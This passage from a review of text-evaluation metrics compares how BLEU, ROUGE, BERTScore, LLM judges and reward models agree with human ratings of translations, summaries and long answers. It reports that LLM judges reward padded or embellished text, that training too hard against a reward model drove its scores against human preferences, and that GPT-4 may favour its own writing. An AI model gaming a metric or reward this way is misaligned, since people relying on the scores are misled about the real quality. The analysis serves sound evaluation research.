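A Kendall correlation of τ means the metric orders a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs as the raters do. Averaged over the seven directions, this fraction is 62% for BLEU and 68% for BERTScore, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a good reason to choose BERTScore over BLEU for scoring single sentences, though BERTScore still gets nearly a third of the pairs wrong.

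A metric can have a system-level correlation close to 1 with human ratings and still fail to pick the best system. Zhang and colleagues built 10,000 artificial systems for each translation direction by taking each sentence's translation from a randomly chosen real system. They then repeatedly drew 100 of these systems and checked whether the one with the highest metric score was also the one that raters scored highest. For Czech, BERTScore's correlation over the artificial systems was 0.978, but it picked the top-rated system in only 17.5% of the draws, against 13.4% for BLEU. For German, BERTScore picked the top-rated system in 82.4% of the draws and BLEU in 80.3%.

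### Five systems from Turkish

BLEU did better than BERTScore at the system level only for Turkish to English, where results vary widely even among versions of BERTScore.

| Turkish to English | Five real systems | 10,000 artificial systems |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | 0.791 | 0.846 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.054 | 0.540 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.499 | 0.760 |
| BERTScore F1 with idf | 0.826 | 0.453 |
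| BLEU | 0.657 | 0.586 |

Of the four BERTScore versions, the one with idf weighting follows human ratings most closely on the five real systems but least closely on the artificial systems, which are only mixtures of those five. On the artificial systems, F1 without idf weighting also overtakes BLEU.

The Turkish system-level correlations come from only five systems, too few to show how the metrics compare. The approximate 95% confidence interval for F1's correlation of 0.499 runs from −0.69 to 0.96, and BLEU's runs from −0.54 to 0.97. A similar metric, YiSi-1, had a correlation of 0.958, yet Zhang and colleagues' significance test found no metric significantly better than either F1 or BLEU. At the segment level, where the Turkish result rests on about 9,000 pairs, BERTScore's correlation is twice BLEU's, much as in the other languages. The 0.499 is therefore poor evidence that BERTScore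 works poorly for Turkish. The 0.990 for Czech also comes from five systems, so it is weaker evidence in BERTScore's favour than it looks.

Whether BERTScore correlates well with human judgement can also depend on whether one uses its precision, recall or F1 score. For the 12 teams in the 2015 image captioning competition, recall had a correlation of 0.888 with the human verdicts, F1 0.322 and precision −0.105, while BLEU had a correlation of −0.019. Zhang and colleagues generally recommend F1, even though recall did much better here.

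### How averages hide unfair scores

A metric can rank systems almost perfectly and still score individual paraphrases too low. Suppose a metric gives each sentence its true quality on a scale from 0 to 100, but subtracts 20 points whenever the wording differs from the reference. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume all of a system's sentences are equally good.

| System | Human rating | Metric, if every system rewords 25% of sentences | Metric, if E rewords 60% |
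|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| B | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| C | 70 | 65 | 65 |
| D | 80 | 75 | 75 |
| E | 84 | 79 | 72 |
| Correlation with the ratings | | 1.00 | 0.98 |

If every system rewords a quarter of its sentences, each loses 5 points on average, so the metric ranks them correctly. On a test set of 500 sentences, chance would typically move a system's average by only about 0.4 points. The metric is much less accurate on single sentences. Whenever D keeps the reference's wording and E doesn't, D's sentence gets 80 points and E's better one gets 64. The metric therefore misjudges 0.75 × 0.25 = 19% of the sentence comparisons between D and E, even though its system-level correlation is perfect.

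If E rewords 60% of its sentences, its average score falls by 12 points, to 3 points below D's, although E is the best system. The metric then gets 45% of the sentence comparisons between D and E wrong. The correlation hardly changes, because the other four systems still line up perfectly and E is only slightly out of place. Using 5,000 sentences reduces chance variation to about a third, but D still leads by 3 points.

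BLEU's formula has hardly changed since 2002, but its correlation with human ratings between English and German has varied from year to year, possibly because the competing systems changed. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, suggest that the correlation was low for most of 2006 to 2012 because strong rule-based systems took part, which tended to get low BLEU scores despite their quality. By 2016 only a few of these still competed, and human judges, like BLEU, mostly preferred the statistical systems. For the neural systems that followed, most metrics correlated highly with human ratings.

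### Bad systems make metrics look good

The example also shows how much a correlation depends on the weakest systems. In the last column, the correlation falls from 0.98 to 0.95 without A, to 0.84 without A and B, and to −1 with only D and E left, even though the metric and its scores stay the same.

Mathur and colleagues found this effect in the 2019 WMT data. Pearson's coefficient gives a lot of weight to extreme points, so one terrible system that every metric recognises as terrible can produce a high correlation by itself. They identified such outliers from the human ratings alone, using the median absolute deviation (MAD), which extreme values barely affect:

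MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|)

Here s stands for the systems' human scores. A system counts as an outlier if its score is more than 2.5 MADs from the median. They then recomputed the correlations without the outliers. Their study included YiSi-1 but not BERTScore. YiSi-1 is a similar metric that also compares BERT embeddings of the translation and the reference, while YiSi-2 compares the translation with the source sentence.

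| | BLEU: all systems | BLEU: without outliers | YiSi-1: all | YiSi-1: without | YiSi-2: all | YiSi-2: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German (22 systems, 2 outliers) | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English to Kazakh (11 systems, 2 outliers) | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Gujarati to English (11 systems, 1 outlier) | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.00 | −0.57 | 0.82 |

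For English to German, YiSi-2's correlation of 0.92 with human ratings came entirely from the outliers. Among the other 20 systems, its scores did not correlate with the ratings. BLEU looked almost as good as YiSi-1 with the outliers included, but it did worse once they were removed. YiSi-1's advantage supports the use of embeddings, and BERTScore probably shares it.

Gujarati shows the opposite effect. Most metrics scored the bad system too high, so leaving it out raised their correlations. Mathur and colleagues therefore warn against reporting only the correlations without outliers, because that would hide the metrics' mistake.

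### Comparing only good systems

The organisers of the 2019 metrics task had found that in seven of 18 translation directions, the correlation between metric scores and human ratings fell as they narrowed the comparison to the best systems. With only the top four systems, it approached zero or became negative. It looked as though metrics stop working once translations get good.

Mathur and colleagues doubt that explanation. As the group narrowed, the correlation rose for English to Chinese, where the best systems came close to human translators, but fell for English to Kazakh, where even the best were far from human quality. They also computed the correlation for each group of four neighboring systems in the ranking. For German to English, BLEU's correlation was 1 for the systems in places two to five and −1 for those in places one to four. Swapping one system can't change a metric's reliability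 that much, so groups of four are too small to measure it. The systems in such a group may also be so close in quality that their human ratings differ only by chance.

*Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* (Peyrard, 2019) found that metrics that agree about average summaries disagree about high-scoring ones. The available human ratings came from competitions in 2008 and 2009, and newer systems scored higher than nearly all the rated summaries. Peyrard used an algorithm to produce about 160,000 summaries, optimising each of five metrics in turn, and kept those that beat a standard baseline on at least one metric. The Kendall correlation between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L was 0.53 on the competition summaries and −0.19 on the high-scoring ones. Between ROUGE-2 and a very similar word-pair metric, it fell from 0.89 to 0.28.

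The study had no human ratings in the upper range, so it shows that some of the metrics must be wrong there, but not which ones. The selection also exaggerates the disagreement between metrics, because a summary that qualified for its high ROUGE-2 score may have any ROUGE-L score. The set therefore contains many summaries that are good on one metric and mediocre on another.

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the experiments and found that metrics disagree within any narrow range of scores, including low ones. They suspect that summaries with similar scores are similar to each other and therefore hard to rank. This fits the translation results. The difficulty seems to come from comparing similar outputs rather than from high quality itself. Developers still face it because their new system is usually close to their old one.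 Mathur and colleagues conclude that a developer who relies on a metric must either demand impractically large improvements in the score or accept many changes that people wouldn't notice or would dislike.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Lavie and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that large language models, when used to evaluate translations, did well at ranking systems, while reference-based baseline metrics did better on single segments. Neither approach performed well across the full range of languages.

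*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, cites the findings paper of the 2026 task, which is subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *CompactQE*. Their models, which have fewer than 30 billion parameters and judge translations without a reference, correlated better with human ratings at the system level than traditional neural metrics did. A judge without a reference can't mark a translation down for departing from one, though it may prefer some styles for other reasons.

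Outside translation, the correlations are lower and less consistent. Oliva and colleagues reviewed two decades of such studies and found contradictions on nearly every point. Rankel and colleagues reported in 2013 that ROUGE-1, the most widely used version of ROUGE, was the weakest version on news summaries and ROUGE-4 was the strongest, but ROUGE-1 did best in later work on another dataset. Stent and colleagues concluded in 2005 that metrics measure correct content better than fluency. Reiter and Belz found the reverse for weather forecasts in 2009, and most metrics in their study agreed better with non-experts than with experts. A correlation measured with crowd workers may therefore overstate how well a metric would agree with the doctors or engineers who will read a system's output.

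Some comparisons remain useful despite this variation. *LEXARA-RF* (Palani and Setlur, 2026) studied assistants that answer questions about data with a chart and a written explanation. Two experts rated 120 responses from eight language models. The rank correlation with their ratings was 0.18 for BLEU, 0.24 for ROUGE-L and 0.46 for BERTScore, so BERTScore still followed human ratings more closely than the word-counting metrics on a task very unlike translation.

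BERTScore did less well than Palani and Setlur's own measures, which need no reference and had a median correlation of 0.60. The best of these check facts, for example by recalculating the chart's values from the data, and reached 0.68 to 0.74. Others, in which a language model judges qualities such as insightfulness, reached only 0.42 to 0.52, about the same as BERTScore. Comparing an explanation with a reference can't reveal that the chart shows sales when the user asked for profit.

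Palani and Setlur also examined 36 responses on which their new measures clearly disagreed with older, reference-based versions of the same measures. In 44% of these cases the response was a valid alternative to the reference, and in another 32% it expressed the same information in other words. The remaining 24% were true errors. Most of the disagreements therefore came from legitimate variation that a reference can't cover, although the older measures weren't BERTScore and these 36 responses weren't typical.

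*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) compares automatic metrics with two evaluators' ratings of answers to 96 questions in French. The answers came from a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, which looked up passages in company documents and gave them to a language model to write the answer. METEOR, an older metric that some researchers consider obsolete, correlated well with the ratings, although the strongest results came from RAGChecker, a set of metrics based on language models. METEOR may have done well because many of the questions asked who, when or how many. A correct answer to such a question has to contain a particular name or number, which leaves little room for paraphrase. With 96 questions and one system, the confidence intervals were wide.

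### Texts written to exploit the metric

All these studies score texts that weren't produced to score well on the metric. This can no longer be assumed, because developers also use metrics to train systems and select their outputs. Some translation systems generate many candidates and submit the one that an automatic metric rates highest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking may favour such systems, and says that the later human ranking will replace it.

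Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, argue that a metric needs both statistical alignment, meaning that its scores correlate with human ratings, and strategic alignment, meaning that an author can't gain by leaving out information or embellishing the text. They test strategic alignment in two ways. In a degradation test, they remove or corrupt content, for instance by deleting every other sentence, and the score should fall. In a manipulation test, they rephrase the text, pad it with empty sentences or make its claims more extreme, and the score should not rise.

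They applied these tests to peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. The table also includes two metrics based on mutual information, which measures how much one text reveals about another.

| | Rank correlation with ratings (four datasets) | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30) | Degradations that failed to lower it (of 37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judges (four models) | 0.21 to 0.63 | 18 to 26 | 4 to 10 |
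| Mutual information, claim by claim | 0.20 to 0.47 | 0 | 3 |
| Mutual information, whole text | 0.04 to 0.29 | 0 | 15 |
| BERTScore | −0.13 to 0.25 | – | – |

The LLM judges correlated most strongly with human ratings but were easy to manipulate. They also tended to reward texts that an author could write without doing the work. When a model answered medical questions without the detailed evidence, one judge's average score rose by 1.18 standard deviations.

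The claim-by-claim metric splits the reference into single statements and asks a language model whether the candidate supports each one. It asks the same about statements from the reference for an unrelated task, and subtracts the second result from the first. Vague or generic content tends to support both sets about equally, so it gains nothing. The theoretical basis is the data-processing inequality:

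I(σ(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Rewriting a candidate text without further information about the reference can preserve or reduce the mutual information between the two texts, but can't increase it. This guarantee applies only to the true mutual information, which nobody can calculate for real texts. If the average score is within ε of the true value for every version of the texts, rewriting can still raise the score by up to 2ε.

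In Xu and colleagues' tests, the whole-text version resisted all 30 manipulations but missed 15 of the 37 degradations. Its resistance may therefore come partly from being insensitive to changes in general, which is why both kinds of test are needed. The manipulations were also fixed in advance, and training a system against a metric may produce others.

The manipulation and degradation tests covered the LLM judges and the mutual-information metrics but not BERTScore, though its formula suggests one weakness. Added words, including padding, lower precision but not recall, provided they hardly change the vectors of the existing words. F1 therefore penalizes padding somewhat, while recall doesn't penalize it at all. On the image captions, recall correlated most closely with the human verdicts, so choosing the version with the highest correlation would have meant choosing the one that doesn't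 penalize padding.

Strategic alignment doesn't solve the paraphrase problem, because Xu and colleagues require only that rephrasing doesn't raise the score. A metric that lowers the score of every paraphrase would meet that requirement.

### What a correlation can't show

A correlation of 0.46 is hard to judge without knowing how well the raters agree. If two raters' scores correlate at r and their errors are independent, a metric that measured quality perfectly would correlate with their average at only √(2r / (1 + r)). The scores of Brabant's two evaluators had a correlation of 0.85, which puts the limit at 0.96. In Garcés Arias (2026), *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation*, two people rated 300 continuations of news and encyclopedia texts, and their ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.529, so the limit is about 0.83. So errors in the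 ratings may explain part of the gap between a metric's correlation and 1.

A correlation also doesn't show why a metric fails. Suppose two metrics each rank 80 of 100 pairs as people do. One gets 20 pairs wrong because it scores paraphrases too low, and the other because it doesn't lower the score enough when a negation is missing. Both have a Kendall correlation of 0.6, but the first is unsuitable for comparing systems with different styles and the second for checking medical advice. Similarly, BERTScore's segment-level correlations show that it often disagrees with the raters, but not how much of the disagreement comes from wording. Measuring that requires matched sentences.

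A metric may correlate well with human ratings without measuring the quality of the text. Brabant imagines a metric that looks only at the question and gives easy questions high scores. Its scores would correlate with the ratings because systems tend to answer easy questions better, but it would give every system the same score. Researchers can't detect this flaw by studying a single system, but they can by comparing two answers to the same question, since the question is equally difficult for both.

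## Preference experiments: what readers choose and what the metrics predict

In a preference experiment, people read two or more texts written for the same input and say which they like best. A metric passes on a pair if it gives the higher score to the text they chose. As with the matched sentences, random scores would pass half the time. These experiments have produced the clearest cases of BERTScore ranking whole systems in the wrong order, though it is harder to establish why this happens.

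### Readers preferred the summaries with the lowest scores

For years, the best summarization systems learned from large collections of news articles paired with summaries, and researchers scored new systems against other summaries from the same collections. Models that follow written instructions don't need this training. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) tested whether readers liked the summaries such a model wrote. Their results gave researchers reason to doubt ROUGE and BERTScore even when the differences in score were large, which researchers had trusted until then.

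The study compared three systems. BRIO was trained to imitate the summaries in two standard collections, one from CNN and the Daily Mail and one from the BBC (XSum). T0 follows instructions but was also trained on both collections. Text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, was given only the article and a request to summarize it in three sentences (for CNN) or one (for the BBC).

Goyal and colleagues chose 100 articles from each news source, all from March to June 2022 because GPT-3 was unlikely to have been trained on articles that recent. Three crowd workers read each article's summaries and picked the best and the worst, with ties allowed. They received no definition of a good summary and were told to choose based on what they would like to see when browsing the web. The metrics need reference summaries, so Goyal and colleagues computed them on 500 older articles from each collection. For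 each system, the table gives the share of articles for which most readers chose it as best or worst, and its metric scores.

| | Best | Worst | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN: GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 24.7 | 0.858 |
| CNN: BRIO | 36% | 24% | 31.4 | 0.864 |
| CNN: T0 | 8% | 67% | 28.5 | 0.859 |
| BBC: GPT-3 | 57% | 15% | 20.6 | 0.869 |
| BBC: BRIO | 20% | 56% | 41.0 | 0.901 |
| BBC: T0 | 30% | 29% | 35.8 | 0.896 |

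Readers clearly preferred GPT-3 on both sources, yet it had the lowest scores on both. It was 6.7 ROUGE-L points behind BRIO on CNN and 20.4 behind on the BBC, although researchers had considered differences of 5 points or more a reliable sign of human preference. Of the six pairs of systems, three per source, BERTScore and ROUGE-L each matched the readers' ranking on only one, BRIO over T0 on CNN.

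BERTScore also barely separated the systems on CNN. If the scores are raw values from the default English model, rescaling them gives 0.16 for GPT-3, 0.17 for T0 and 0.20 for BRIO. Yet readers named T0's summary the worst for two thirds of the articles.

The readers' preference for GPT-3 is fairly solid evidence for comparing the systems, even though all three readers of an article agreed on GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles. GPT-3's lead over the runner-up was statistically significant on both sources. About 30% of BRIO's BBC summaries were obviously broken (one consisted of a photo credit), and Goyal and colleagues helped BRIO by replacing these with better attempts before readers saw them. The readers judged different articles from those used to compute the metrics, which weakens the comparison between the two, but this alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points.

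### Why the scores were so low

GPT-3's summaries differed from the references in length and content as well as wording, and the references were often poor, so its low metric scores can't be attributed to paraphrasing alone.

Length can be estimated roughly. If a summary of c words shares k words with a reference of r words, its ROUGE-1 score is

F1 = 2k / (c + r).

GPT-3's longer summaries explain only part of its lower ROUGE-1 score. References in the CNN collection average 46 words, while in the readers' experiment BRIO's summaries averaged about 58 words and GPT-3's about 68. BRIO's score of 0.385 corresponds to roughly 20 shared words. A 68-word summary that also shared 20 words would score 0.35, but GPT-3 scored 0.319. Even if GPT-3's extra words added no matches, length would explain only about half of the gap. The same calculation for the BBC summaries explains about a third. These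 fractions are approximate because the calculation combines lengths from the new articles with scores from the old ones. Length doesn't explain the readers' choices well either. The correlation between a summary's extra length and its extra votes was 0.17 on CNN and 0.02 on the BBC.

The systems also chose different content. For a CNN article about mortgages, BRIO reported that the 30-year rate averaged 5.09% in the week ending June 2. GPT-3 left out the figure and explained that rates remained well above the previous year's and that the central bank was raising interest rates to control inflation. Across all the CNN articles, GPT-3 used 10.5 names, dates and figures per 100 words, and BRIO used 12.9. A reader may well prefer the explanation, but if the reference gives the figure, a metric that accepts synonyms still won't match the explanation to it.

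Some of the references are also poor summaries. The CNN references are website highlights of the kind that SummEval also includes. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), people gave these highlights an average rating of 5.54 on a scale from 1 to 7. Copying the article's first three sentences got 6.23, or an estimated 5.68 after an adjustment for length. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 articles for which the copied sentences scored at least three points higher than the highlights. In 13, the highlights omitted a key point, often because CNN writes them for people who have already seen the headline. In 10, they contained information that wasn't in the article.

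XSum has a different flaw. Each reference is the first sentence of a BBC article, which was removed from the text that systems summarize, so the reference may contain information that the remaining text doesn't. A system can still raise its score by learning the style of these sentences. Goyal and colleagues found evidence of this in a fourth collection, Newsroom, the only one T0 hadn't been trained on. T0 had a higher BERTScore than GPT-3 on the other three collections, but on Newsroom it scored 0.849 and GPT-3 scored 0.859.

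The remaining factor is wording. GPT-3 didn't always reword the article most. In its BBC summaries, 42% of the bigrams didn't occur in the article, compared with 61% for BRIO and 67% for T0. Yet GPT-3's metric scores fell furthest behind on this dataset, XSum. This may be because XSum's reference summaries reword the articles heavily, with 82% new bigrams. GPT-3 stayed close to the article and therefore far from the reference, which isn't what people usually mean when they say that a metric penalizes paraphrase.

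Goyal and colleagues also tried metrics that don't use a reference, which should have ranked the systems correctly if the references were the whole problem. None of them matched the readers on both sources, as Goyal and colleagues conclude, but two came close. SUPERT compares a summary with important sentences from the article, and BLANC measures how much a summary helps a language model with the article's text. Both ordered five of the six pairs as the readers did; the exception was that they put BRIO slightly above GPT-3 on CNN. This suggests that the references caused much of the trouble. But such metrics tend to favour summaries that copy from the article, and GPT-3 copied the most on the BBC, so they may have reached the right order there because of copying rather than quality.

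The experiment shows that ROUGE and BERTScore can rank systems in nearly the reverse of readers' order, but it doesn't establish that paraphrase is the cause. Testing that would require rewriting GPT-3's summaries in the references' phrasing, keeping their content and length the same, and measuring how much of the gap disappears.

### A case where wording visibly matters

The effect of wording is easier to see in summaries of customer reviews. In *Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5*, Bhaskar, Fabbri and Durrett (2022) used the same GPT-3 model to summarize opinions on one aspect of a hotel, such as its rooms or food, from about 100 reviews. The model tended to attribute opinions to the reviewers, writing "The reviewers found the rooms to be clean" where a reference summary would have "The rooms were clean."

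The two sentences give a traveller the same information. But only three of the second sentence's eight words match the four-word reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 2 × 3 / (8 + 4) = 0.50, while "The rooms were dirty" scores 0.75. The model used the longer construction repeatedly, so it lost points throughout the test set.

AceSum, an older system trained on hotel reviews, scored 32.4 on ROUGE-1, while the GPT-3.5 set-ups scored between 23.0 and 25.2. AceSum also led on BERTScore, but by less, with 89.8 against 88.5 to 89.1. Despite these higher scores, AceSum wrote in one published example that "the bathroom had a king size bed and a sofa".

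The human scores only partly reverse this ranking. The three researchers themselves rated summaries for 50 combinations of hotel and subject. They found the GPT-3.5 summaries more relevant to the subject, at 3.93 to 4.60 out of 5 against AceSum's 3.62. AceSum scored slightly higher on factual support, with the full 3 points against about 2.9 for the GPT-3.5 set-ups, and on reflecting the reviewers' main opinions. AceSum's advantage was therefore smaller than its ROUGE scores suggested, but a reader who cared only about accuracy might still have ranked it first.

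The contrast was clearer for reviews of products and local businesses. FewSum, another specialised system, had the highest ROUGE-1 scores on both kinds of review (32.5 and 34.1), while GPT-3.5 scored between 25.7 and 27.1. But FewSum got the lowest ratings for reflecting the main opinions (4.30 out of 5, against 4.63 to 4.73 for GPT-3.5) and for showing which of two opposing views was more common. The raters agreed less with one another on these reviews. Ratings by a system's own developers are also weaker evidence than choices by outside readers.

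GPT-3.5 made mistakes, mostly ones that neither metric detects well. In one case, a single guest had complained about a hotel's location, and the summary attributed the complaint to "a few reviewers". This error barely affects the overlap with a reference, but it matters to someone choosing a hotel.

### Predicting the preferred system in 36 settings

Goyal and colleagues' comparison involves only a few systems, so it can't give a general success rate. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, counted how often each of four automatic methods picked the system that people preferred. They used three models (GPT-4, FlanT5 and StableLM), which form three pairs, and 100 articles from each of three news collections. Professional proofreaders ranked the summaries four times, each time with a different question in mind:

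- which summary they preferred overall
- which they would prefer if they were monitoring the news for important world events
- which best captured the main details
- which had the fewest unnecessary details.

There are 36 settings, one for each combination of three model pairs, three collections and four questions. A method passes in a setting if it picks the model with the higher human win rate, however small the lead.

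| Method | Accuracy | Settings passed, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 78% | 28 |
| GPT-4, given the same instructions as the proofreaders | 78% | 28 |
| BERTScore | 56% | 20 |
| G-Eval, which prompts a language model for scores | 44% | 16 |
| Guessing | 50% | 18 |

Shaib and colleagues write that all four methods do better than chance. But guessing would pass in 18 of the 36 settings on average, and G-Eval passed in fewer. BERTScore passed in 20, and if the settings are independent, guessing would do at least that well about three times in ten.

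The comparison between ROUGE and BERTScore is much less certain than it looks, though, because the settings aren't independent. Neither metric's score depends on the question, so for a given pair of models and a given collection, each metric predicts the same winner for all four questions. That leaves only nine separate predictions per metric. Changing one prediction can change the total by as many as four settings, so ROUGE's lead of eight could come from just two predictions. Even the nine aren't fully independent, because the three pairs in a collection involve the same three models and the same articles. The result is a good reason not to assume that BERTScore is better than ROUGE at picking summarization systems, but it is weak evidence that ROUGE is generally better.

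(GPT-4's 28 also needs some caution. Two of the three pairs included its own summaries, and language models sometimes favour their own writing.)

The proofreaders' preferences depended on the question. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, they preferred StableLM's summary to GPT-4's only 21% of the time overall. When asked which summary best captured the main details, they preferred StableLM's 76% of the time. Between StableLM and FlanT5, the win rate fell from 54% overall to 47% for monitoring world events. This is also a reversal, but it is small enough to be due to chance.

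A metric that compares a summary only with a reference ranks two summaries the same way whatever the reader's purpose. If readers prefer GPT-4 for one purpose and StableLM for another, as in the first reversal, that ranking must be wrong for one of the purposes. Recognizing paraphrases better would not help, because both preferences concern the same texts.

### Selecting for ROUGE and selecting for human choices

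A metric can also be tested by using it to select texts and asking people whether the selected texts are any good. Stiennon and colleagues did this at OpenAI with summaries of posts from the website Reddit. They collected 64,832 human comparisons of summaries and used them to train a reward model, a language model that reads a post and a summary and returns a number r. For two summaries A and B of the same post, the numbers are meant to satisfy

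probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A's number is higher by 1, the predicted probability is 73%. Unlike ROUGE, the reward model needs no reference.

To compare ROUGE with the reward model, the OpenAI team had a model write up to 2,048 summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score or the highest reward. Choosing by ROUGE means picking the summary most similar to the one the post's author wrote. People then compared the chosen summaries with the authors' own. As the number of summaries per post grew, quality under ROUGE peaked sooner than under the reward model, at a substantially lower level, and then declined. Optimizing too heavily for the reward model also caused problems. In another experiment, the team trained models with increasing intensity to score well on an early version of it, and its predictions eventually became negatively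 correlated with human preferences.

Part of the problem is again that the reference wasn't the best available text. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the reward model to the human-written references 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the references, the figure was 43%. Yet the models trained on human choices had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the models trained only to imitate. They also wrote longer summaries, which explains about a third of their advantage at 6.7 billion parameters.

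The next table shows how often several predictors agreed with a person's choice between two summaries. Both summaries come from the same model, so a predictor can't do well just by favoring the better model.

| Pairs of summaries written by | ROUGE | The longer summary | 6.7-billion reward model | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an imitating model, on Reddit posts | 57% | 57% | 70% | 71% |
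| a model trained on human choices, on Reddit posts | 50% | 56% | 62% | 60% |
| an imitating model, on news articles | 55% | 62% | 67% | 67% |

For summaries from the model trained on human choices, ROUGE predicted people's preferences no better than chance. Those pairs were hard for people too, who agreed with one another only 60% of the time, but the reward model still predicted their choices better than chance. On news articles, picking the longer summary predicted choices better than ROUGE did. For the imitating model, how much a summary copied from the post was about as good a predictor as ROUGE, at 56%. This matters for reading later studies of the same data, because not all of them compare summaries with a reference. *SAGE* (2025), a benchmark for measures of text similarity, instead predicts that people will choose the summary closer to the original post.

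One check by Stiennon and colleagues resembles the near-copy experiments, though they didn't test BERTScore. They swapped the roles of the people in summaries, which makes a summary false but leaves most of its words in place. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. Its access to the post evidently helps with errors of this kind. The model did worse with length and repetition. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. When a post's title was compared with the same title printed twice, the model scored the single title higher only 58% of the time.

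### Experts comparing long answers

An answer to a question such as "Why do people go bald on top of the head?" can draw on anything its writer knows, whereas a summary has to stick to its article. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to compare pairs of paragraph-length answers to questions from Reddit. Each pair contained either two human answers or a popular human answer and one by GPT-3. The experts took 15 to 30 minutes per question and explained each choice in writing.

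Xu and colleagues then checked how often 12 automatic metrics matched the experts' choices. They added comparisons from two earlier studies: one involving WebGPT, an OpenAI system that looks up its answers on the web, and Hurdles, a 2021 study by Krishna and colleagues.

| Comparison | Pairs | BERTScore | ROUGE | The longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, various pairs | 129 | 57% | 58% | 68% |
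| WebGPT against people | 637 | 57% | 53% | 52% |
| WebGPT answers against each other | 1,923 | 51% | 53% | 57% |
| Hurdles, models against people | 419 | 46% | 43% | 61% |
| Hurdles, models against each other | 370 | 61% | 52% | 48% |

The experts compared too few pairs to show whether BERTScore did better than guessing. It predicted their choice in 57% of 109 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 66%. The history questions were excluded because they had no spare answer to use as a reference. The experts agreed with one another in about 80% of cases, so a metric could have scored well above 57%. The WebGPT result is more decisive because it covers 1,923 pairs. BERTScore's accuracy there was 51%, so it was almost no help in predicting which of two answers people would choose.

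On the 370 pairs in the last row, BERTScore's agreement with people was modest, but clearly better than chance and much better than ROUGE's. When people judged only which answer was more coherent, BERTScore predicted 69% of their choices in the same kind of comparison, more than any other metric in the study. It lost this advantage when a person had written one of the two answers. People chose the human answer in 81% of those pairs, but BERTScore gave the preferred answer the higher score in only 46%. So a metric that can help to choose between two similar models may be useless for judging whether either writes as well as a person.

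The experts' explanations suggest why similarity to a reference is such a poor guide to their preferences. On the baldness question, one expert preferred GPT-3's answer because it described both hormonal and environmental causes, while the human answer covered only one theory. GPT-3's answer would have lost precision for its additional content if the reference had also covered only that theory. Xu and colleagues analysed 50 explanations by experts and 50 by the crowd workers who had judged WebGPT. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowd workers 20 times. Completeness was a deciding factor in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowd workers'. Crowd workers more often based their choices on brevity and specific detail. Both groups cared most about whether the answer was easy to follow.

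Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) found a similar pattern on a larger scale in *LFQA-HP-1M*. They assembled 1.3 million pairs of long answers, recording which one people preferred, and scored a sample of about 5,000 pairs on nine qualities. Completeness and coherence were the strongest predictors of the preferred answer. However, many of the preferences were inferred from forum votes. The researchers who compiled the forum data assumed that people preferred a comment if it had more votes than one posted earlier, but voters may never have compared the two.

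### Closed questions and open ones

BERTScore can agree quite well with human judgement of long answers when there is little room for the answers to differ in content. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) had people rate answers by seven language models for correctness and informativeness. People rated each answer separately rather than choosing between two, but the ratings still show where a metric would probably pick the better answer. The table gives the metrics' rank correlations with these ratings.

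| Questions | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | GPT-4 with detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiEval: factual, with closed answers | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| ASQA: factual but ambiguous | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| ANTIQUE: open-ended | −0.24 | −0.08 | 0.85 |

On WikiEval, whose questions come from recent Wikipedia pages, BERTScore matched human ratings slightly better than GPT-4 did. A correct answer to these questions has to contain particular facts, and a good reference contains them too. The raters could also see the reference next to each answer, which may have brought their ratings closer to the scores of any metric that uses it. ROUGE-L did just as well as BERTScore, so the result doesn't show that BERTScore is especially good at handling paraphrase.

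On ANTIQUE, a set of questions from the website Yahoo! Answers, people tended to give higher ratings to answers with lower BERTScores, with an overall correlation of −0.24. When the seven models were analysed separately, BERTScore had almost no relation to the ratings, with an average correlation of 0.02. The overall figure seems to pool all the answers, so it probably reflects differences between models, with those whose answers people rated higher tending to get lower BERTScores. Length may have contributed, because BERTScore fell as answers grew longer.

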